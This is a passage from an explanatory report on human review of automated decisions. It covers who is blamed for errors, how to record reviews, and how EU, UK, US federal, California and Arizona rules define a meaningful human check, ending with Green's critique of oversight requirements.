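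Findings on how much people blame the machine are also mixed. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible for an accident than a human driver, and another in which they judged a crash caused by automation more harshly. It also describes an experiment about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. People blamed a human pilot much more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. A designer therefore can't use general attitudes to AI to predict whom people will blame.

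### What a designer can settle in advance

The designer can make it easier to find out afterwards who could have prevented the mistake, but can't control whom newspapers or juries blame. This requires a record, a clear statement of what the approval covers, and a named person responsible for everything it doesn't cover.

The record should include the screen as the clerk saw it, with the available documents, the software's suggestion, when it appeared and the choices she had. Saving only her final click and the current version of the file is not enough, because someone may have added a document since. The record should also include the clerk's first opinion and the software's known error rate at the time. The mock jurors' reaction suggests that an error rate can change how people judge a disagreement with the machine.

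The record also needs to include the clerk's workload. If it shows that the one-off payment was on page 14 but not that she had six minutes for the file, she will look careless rather than rushed, and the record will help shift blame from the office to her.

A line above the buttons can specify what the clerk is approving: "You confirm that you have read documents 1 to 6 and that they support your decision. You do not confirm that the file is complete or that the income rule is correct." This also shows her what to check. A line such as "You are responsible for this decision" holds her responsible for everything without helping her check any of it.

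**The remaining parts** each need an owner who can change them. In the housing office, the list could look like this:

| What can go wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The documents on the screen do not support the decision | The clerk |
| The software left out a document or misread it | The manager of the software, who can switch the feature off |
| The software applies the income rule wrongly | The head of benefits policy, who approves every rule before use |
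| The clerk had too little time | Her team leader, who sets the daily number of files |
| The filter never sent the case to a person | The official who set the filter's limits |

Naming someone who can't fix the problem only moves the blame from one powerless person to another. If the software's manager can't get the supplier to make corrections, the office has to require them in the supplier's contract or stop using the feature. The list of who is responsible also doesn't bind a court, which applies its own rules about what each party owes the applicant.

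Suppose the family appeals and shows that the March income included a one-off payment. The record shows that the software had merged this payment with the salary and that the bank statement was missing from the clerk's screen. Her decision was reasonable given the information she had. The manager of the software now has to find the other files with merged payments, which blaming the clerk would not have revealed.

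## What the law counts as a human decision

The family that lost its flat might complain to a regulator or go to court. Its rights may depend on who made the decision, because several laws apply only if software decided by itself. This gives an organisation a legal reason to have a person confirm the software's decision, so lawmakers and regulators have had to work out what that person must do for the decision to count as human.

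### When a click is not a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) lists three exceptions: contracts, legal authorisation and consent. An organisation that relies on one of them must still protect the person, for example by letting them contest the decision before a human.

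Refusing housing support clearly has a legal effect. If the software sent refusals by itself, the office would probably need a law that allows this. Article 22 does not apply if the clerk makes the decision, so the office would like her click to count as her decision.

A decision that a person confirms often doesn't count as a human decision in law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, endorsed guidelines in 2018 under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. According to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*, regulators also expect reviewers to actively check the recommendation, consider all the input data and take additional factors into account. A clerk who confirms a refusal without opening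 the documents does none of this, so in law the software probably made that decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will pay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA kept the details secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

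The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

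For a designer, this means the last click matters less than how much the score influences the result. The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a high rate of agreement alone doesn't show that the clerk is copying the software. The office has better evidence of how much she relies on the software if it records her view before she sees the software's conclusion. The judgment was about private contracts, but a public office would be unwise to assume that its own scores are different.

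The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that an organisation should treat a system as if it acted alone when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. One of the EDPS's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. This good-practice advice has no legal force, but an office that follows it is less likely to be surprised by a court ruling.

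In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for leaving decisions about drivers entirely to software. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low.

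Uber has appealed, saying it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*. The courts may have to examine what its staff did before a driver lost an account. An Amsterdam appeal court considered that question in a separate case in 2023 and found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in dismissing drivers for alleged fraud. A company that wants its human review to count therefore needs records of what the reviewers did.

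Article 22 has another weakness that better records can't fix. It sorts decisions into two groups, but the quality of a human check ranges from useless to excellent. Suppose the clerk reads every file and catches 40% of wrong refusals. Her involvement is probably meaningful, so Article 22 does not protect the families whose cases make up the other 60%. They may have an ordinary right of appeal, but they lose the special right to a human review because a human has already reviewed their case.

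### The AI Act's demands on the product

The EU's AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes software that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits, and the Act covers systems that only recommend. A listed system can be exempt if it does not materially influence the outcome, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. But systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, and scoring each housing applicant is profiling.

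Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

The article names automation bias and requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system gives recommendations. A warning or a training slide would probably achieve little, judging by Skitka's follow-up experiment. A specific reason to doubt the recommendation, such as the line about the one-off payment on the clerk's new screen, would work better.

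A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The interface should therefore hide the first person's answer from the second, and the system's log has to identify both. However, EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work, where a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom, if they consider the rule disproportionate.

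None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that they were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published nine days earlier, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a developer who follows it can presume that the system complies. Much therefore depends on whether the standards require developers to test their screens on real reviewers or accept a description of the controls.

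### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from 5 February 2026. The new rules let organisations automate more decisions than EU law does, as long as people can get information, give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

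A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), covers only decisions with adverse effects, but the general rule also covers favourable ones.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, says the reviewer should review the decision early enough to affect the outcome, with the discretion and authority to alter it. She also needs training in the system's logic, limits and risks, and has to take into account the data behind the decision. These requirements apply to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

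If the housing office were in Britain, the guidance would affect two arrangements from earlier sections. One was to let the software grant clear cases by itself and send the clerk only possible refusals. The ICO lists *approving* access to housing support among the decisions with a legal effect, so the office would owe the safeguards to the people it pays as well. That makes sense, since a family whose claim is approved may still get too little. The other was to have a colleague recheck a sample of files. This is still a good way to find errors, but it doesn't make the decisions on the other files human.

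The guidance has a gap for simple software. The ICO considers that a system makes no decision of its own if it only applies a rule that a person set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. If the office automatically refused everyone with a recorded income above €1,800, it might argue that its policy staff had decided those cases in advance. But a simple rule can go wrong as badly as a complicated score, for example when it counts a one-off payment as salary.

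The guidance is also lenient in places. As an example of meaningful involvement, it describes a personnel manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from the clocking-in system. It doesn't say whether the manager checked that the clock was working or asked the employee for an explanation.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Review before a decision helps determine whether the decision counts as solely automated. Review can also be a duty in itself, for instance when someone contests an automated decision. The housing office should design these as separate jobs, because a clerk who reviews her own refusal on appeal has a reason to uphold it.

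As proof, the ICO wants a record of how the person was involved. Its earlier advice is more useful for designing one. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes a recommendation to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system *and* cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition avoids flagging careful reviewers who agree most of the time because the system is accurate.

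The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which fits its finding that employers rubber-stamp the rejection of low-scoring job applicants. The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a statutory code will follow, probably not before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, so it will carry more weight than the guidance.

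### Software that doctors can check

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on who makes the decision. A 2016 law exempts software that makes recommendations to health professionals if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, and it must support the professional's judgement rather than replace it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

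The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it last reissued on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it describes a reviewable recommendation in more detail than any of these laws do. The software or its labelling should state the purpose, the intended patients and the data required. It should also explain in plain language how the method works, what data the developers used and how well the method performed in clinical studies. With each recommendation, the doctor should see the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values. The most important information should come first, to avoid overload.

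Software for urgent decisions can't meet the last criterion, however good its explanations are, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review them. The FDA justifies this by saying that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can go unregulated, but it is a regulated device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

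This is a sound principle, and the other laws would benefit from it. If the reviewer cannot check the output in the available time, the developer has to show that the software is safe even without her check. The boundary is vague, though. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision is "time critical".

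The FDA has become more relaxed about software that gives only one answer. It still reads the law as excluding software that gives a specific output or directive from the exemption, and prefers lists of options. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier treatment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". The developer will often be the first to judge whether a second option exists, and a doctor who sees one answer may not think of another.

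A list of options may not leave the doctor freer, since Spitzer's radiologists were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when it headed a list. That is only one experiment, but it is a reason to test how doctors respond instead of counting the options on the screen. The FDA says developers may need to do usability tests "in some cases".

The exemption also depends on what the software is *intended* to let doctors do, so software with good explanations can still qualify even if nobody opens them.

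In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes the agency's proposal to rank device functions by how independently the software acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The ranking would run from functions that only provide information to systems that take clinical action by themselves. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asked whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes an output for patients less directive. The agency is right to ask, since a patient may act on the advice before seeing a doctor.

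### California and Arizona

California's privacy regulations cover companies that use software for significant decisions about people, such as those on loans, housing, jobs or healthcare. From 1 January 2027, these companies must tell people about the software, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules apply only if the software replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making.

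To stay outside them, a company needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These requirements come close to the first three conditions for a meaningful check, but they don't cover time. Much like the British rules, they let companies choose between providing a real reviewer and giving the people affected a set of rights.

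California's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, also cover software that merely *facilitates* a human decision. An employer who adds a careful reviewer to a hiring tool may therefore avoid the privacy rules but is still responsible for any discrimination, which removes the incentive to add a person for show.

Arizona's HB 2175 took effect on 1 July 2026. Before a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. A former Cigna doctor described signing fifty denials in ten seconds, which would be hard to reconcile with "individually". But the law sets no minimum time, and an insurer might argue that a glance at two codes is a review. The requirement of independent judgement is a better argument against such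 a quick review, because two codes give a doctor little to judge.

The table compares what the rules and the related guidance ask for.

| Rule | What the reviewer must see | What she must know | What she must be able to do | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | All relevant data | Enough to judge the case | Change the decision | Record of the human involvement |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Output she can interpret | The system's limits, and the danger of automation bias | Disregard, reverse or stop it | Technical documentation and logs |
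| UK, Article 22A | The data behind the decision | The system's logic, limits and risks | Alter the decision before it takes effect | Record of the human involvement |
| US exemption for clinical software | The basis for the recommendation, and what data is missing | How the software works and how well it performed | Judge for herself, with time to do so | Labelling, and sometimes usability tests |
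| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | The output and other relevant information | How to interpret the output | Make or change the decision | No test of the reviewer |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Each denial, individually | Medicine | Use independent judgement | No minimum time or test |

None of these rules expressly requires organisations to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. An organisation can document her training, access and authority without knowing whether she catches any.

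### Green's objection and the replies

This omission is central to Green's case against human oversight rules. In the final version of his survey, published in 2022, he sorts 41 policies into three approaches. Some restrict decisions made *solely* by software, but an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who does little. Others require that people have discretion to override the software, but evidence suggests they often override the wrong recommendations. A third group calls for *meaningful* oversight, supported by explanations or training, though research gives little reason to think either reliably solves the problem.

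Green argues that if the check doesn't work, the rule legitimises a flawed system and shifts the blame to the reviewer. A case in the EDPS paper fits this argument. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers had assumed doctors would catch such errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision in question at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with their approval.

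Some defenders of human decisions reply that accuracy isn't the only reason to have them. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Binns argues that justice requires someone to consider each person's case on its own terms, while an algorithm treats people according to what they have in common with others. On this view, a family could have a claim to the clerk's judgement even if she made as many mistakes as the software. This is a good reason to want a human decision, but it doesn't justify a token one, because a clerk who confirms a score without reading the file hasn't considered the family's case.

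Others want to repair the rules. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to specify what role the person is meant to play and then regulate the person and the machine as one system. The law has to give a person whose role is to correct errors time and evidence, while someone who is there for applicants to talk to needs other skills. The EDPS accepts that people cannot make up for a defective system and treats oversight as one of several safeguards, along with thorough testing before use.

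In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) proposes building on the AI Act. He assumes that overseers may be incompetent or biased, and borrows remedies from democratic institutions, such as limited terms, decisions by several people and a duty to give reasons. A second layer of people would oversee the overseers. This answers Green's worry about relying on one clerk's vigilance, but it costs more, and the second layer can also become a formality.

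A large study by the EU's Joint Research Centre makes repair look difficult. It ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in personnel work and lending, some of whom received AI recommendations. The EDPS reports that they were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A better screen would not have changed what their employers wanted, so the result supports Green's view that the law should start with the organisation.

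Under his proposal, the agency that wants the software would supply the evidence, and a busy committee might approve it as readily as the clerk approves refusals. The law could help by specifying what evidence counts, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch under their real workload.

Green's position is therefore fairly close to that of those who would repair the rules. He objects only to giving an agency credit for a human check before it has shown that the check works. The AI Act's standards and the British code are still unfinished, so their drafters could ask for that evidence. For example, they could require the housing office to report, before the software's first letter goes out, how many wrong refusals the clerk catches.
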